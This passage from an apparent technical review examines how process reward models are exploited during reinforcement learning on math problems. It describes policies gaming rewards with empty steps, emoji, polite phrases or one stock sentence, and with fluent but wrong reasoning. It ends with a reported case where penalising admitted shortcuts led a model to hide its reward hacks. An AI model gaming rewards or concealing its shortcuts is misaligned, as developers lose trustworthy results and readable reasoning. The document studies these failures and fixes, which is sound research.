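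The policy had learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. One solution, about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which it scored 0.97. Much later in the solution, each step was a single word or an emoji. The PRM scored these steps only 0.1 to 0.2, but every score was above zero and the rewards were added up, so each extra step still increased the total reward. The total came to 146, while a right answer earned only 5 in the main experiments.

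This is a more extreme version of the padding that Setlur and colleagues saw when they rewarded raw values. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward doesn't reliably stop it. When Gao and colleagues tested this length penalty on artificial solutions, repeated steps could still score higher than the correct solution.

Their own two corrections limit the total reward. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, giving $\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$, so a step can lose reward but never earn it. Delta subtracts the next step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps, the reward for step $k$ is

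$$r^{\Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to $r_1$, the score of the first step, however many steps follow. The PRM gives the last step no reward because the answer check already covers it.

With both corrections, the PRM added about 0.9 points over answer checking alone. Across six Qwen models, combining the corrected PRM rewards with answer checking beat answer checking alone on nearly every measure. The strongest model gained little from the whole training process. Its MATH accuracy rose from 83.30% to 83.38% when it wrote its most likely solution.

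Neither correction deals with wrong steps that the PRM scores highly. Suppose a PRM has learned the soft labels for the shirt problem perfectly. One solution starts with sibling D, the false price of $10, which scores 0.75. It then corrects the price to $30, which scores 0.9, and ends at $33. Under Delta, its steps receive −0.15, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 0.75. Another solution starts with sibling C, which validly adds the tax first, and goes straight to $33. Its total is 0.375. Both solutions also get the full reward for the right answer, so the one with the false step gets more reward overall. Clip would also give it more reward if $\eta$ were above 0.375.

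### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that the main cause of this kind of failure is crediting each step with its own reward plus all later rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does. They propose crediting each step with the lowest reward from that step onwards, and giving no credit to steps after the lowest-reward step.

Suppose a PRM that can give negative scores is used to score a solution to the shirt problem. The solution restates the question (0.8), announces a plan (0.6), and then subtracts $25 instead of 25% (−0.5).

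| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Announces a plan | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Takes off $25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When step rewards are summed, training makes the first two steps more likely and the attempt to calculate less likely, so a policy can learn to plan and never calculate. Cheng and colleagues show the same incentive in a real solution with three planning steps followed by six steps of work, some of them wrong. Summing gave positive credit to all three planning steps and negative credit to the other six. The minimum-based method gave negative credit to every step, with the most going to the first wrong step.

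In practice they approximate the minimum by reweighting the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At a low temperature $T$ nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. They used $T = 0.1$.

Their PRM learned from PRM800K's human labels, so rollout labels can't explain its failures. With summed rewards, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80 its average over five tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The minimum-based version remained stable for more than 200 updates. At its best checkpoint it scored about as well as a policy trained on answer checks, and it took roughly 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. (The paper gives its average as 49.3%, against 48.3% for answer checks, but the five scores behind the first figure also average 48.3%.)

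Taking the minimum step score only delayed the reward hacking. At update 270, the PRM rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had begun to output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A PRM that scores from left to right has no information about whether more text will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error.

Adding answer checks on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this and produced the best average, 53.3%. That was five points higher than answer checking alone, but nearly all of this model's lead came from one competition set, AMC23, where the combined policy scored 82.5% and the policy trained on answer checks alone scored 60.0%. The other two base models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points from the combination, spread more evenly over the tests.

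Answer checks can also let bad solutions through. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the PRM's scores, training collapsed again at update 365. Long, highly repetitive solutions had started to reach right answers, so the checker accepted them, and within five updates the policy was repeating itself. Another version compared each step's reward with the average step reward in other solutions, which penalised solutions with more steps. The policy then began writing each solution as one very long step, so the PRM could no longer assess it step by step.

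The minimum is also a less natural choice for a PRM trained on rollouts because, as in best-of-N, a low score for a valid early step such as sibling C would count against a solution that later succeeds.

### High rewards and almost no right answers

Tiwari and colleagues removed answer checking to see what a policy would learn from PRM scores alone. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems, once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and once with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

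With the Skywork PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. By then, the policy was answering every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Like sibling F, that sentence contains no error but does not advance the solution. The Qwen PRM was trained to detect errors, so better correctness labels would not remove this weakness.

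The Skywork policy kept writing full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues checked whether its higher scores came from the reasoning or the wording. They had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics, then scored them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
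| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The same kind of rephrasing lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, so the trained policy had probably learned wording that the PRM it was trained against overrates. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing. With so few right answers, much of that remainder must come from convincing but wrong mathematical content rather than better reasoning.

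These results come from a harsh test. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had few good solutions to learn from and could produce plausible solutions much more easily than correct ones. Developers who have an answer key would normally use it alongside the PRM's scores. The experiment is also weak evidence about rollout labels in particular, because the Qwen team kept only labels that a judge model had confirmed, and the Skywork PRM, though it estimates the chance of success, was not trained purely on rollouts either.

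Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency but don't verify reasoning. Their training runs support this better than their tests on fixed solutions do. One of those tests paired solutions with the wrong questions. According to the main text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised the mismatch and the Qwen PRM largely missed it. In the appendix, however, the average drop in score is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). In a separate test, text optimised to raise the scores of flawed solutions worked very well on the small Skywork PRM but poorly on the two larger PRMs.

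### Using the PRM to choose training examples

The way a developer combines a PRM with answer checking matters. Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even though it was also rewarded for right answers, so the common advice to supplement answer checking with a PRM, and never replace it, is not always enough to prevent these failures.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROF, a method that uses the PRM's scores only to choose which solutions to train on. PROF samples more solutions than it needs and checks their answers. It ranks the solutions with right answers by their average step score and keeps the highest. It either drops solutions with wrong answers at random or ranks them too and keeps those with low scores. (The paper's formula, taken literally, would keep the wrong solutions with high scores.) The method aims for equal numbers of right and wrong answers,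 and marks down solutions that have only one step or a very large number. GRPO then trains the policy on the selected solutions, rewarding only the final answer.

An empty sentence gains nothing under this scheme, because it contains no correct answer and the PRM can't reward it. The table shows average accuracy over five math tests. The blended version adds the average step score to the answer reward.

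| Policy | Answer reward only | Blended rewards | PROF, ranking right answers only | PROF, ranking both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worse than answer reward alone for all three policies, and the solutions grew long and repetitive. PROF beat answer reward alone by 0.7 to 3 points when it ranked only solutions with right answers. Ranking those with wrong answers as well helped the two Qwen policies but not LLaMA, whose solutions probably differ more from those the PRM was trained on. Discarding solutions at random gave only a slight gain, so the PRM's ranking contributes to the improvement. PROF also worked nearly as well with Skywork's small PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues' policy easily exploited. With that PRM and the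 7-billion-parameter policy, PROF averaged 51.0% when it ranked only solutions with right answers, compared with 47.5% for blending.

The effect on reasoning is smaller. Ye and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to check right-answer solutions from the 7-billion-parameter model before training, and Claude found flaws in 26.3% of them. Dropping the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM separated sound solutions from flawed ones only moderately well. Claude found flaws in 6% of right-answer solutions from the trained PROF policy, compared with 8% of those from the policy trained on answers alone.

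PROF limits the damage a PRM can do, but the filter still depends on the PRM's scores. With a PRM that has accurate rollout values, the filter would tend to keep the solution that starts from D and drop the one that starts from C, since both end at $33 and D's steps score higher on average.

### Pressure on what the model writes

Rewards for written steps can also change what a model reveals about its reasoning. Google reported an example from its Gemini 4 Argon model in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small, non-production training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent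 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. Neither run used a rollout-trained PRM, and a penalty on admitted shortcuts differs from a score for each step of a proof or calculation. But a PRM used as a reward also acts on the written text, so a policy could learn to leave out the sentence that reveals an error, such as the one calling $10 the shirt's new price, while still making the error.
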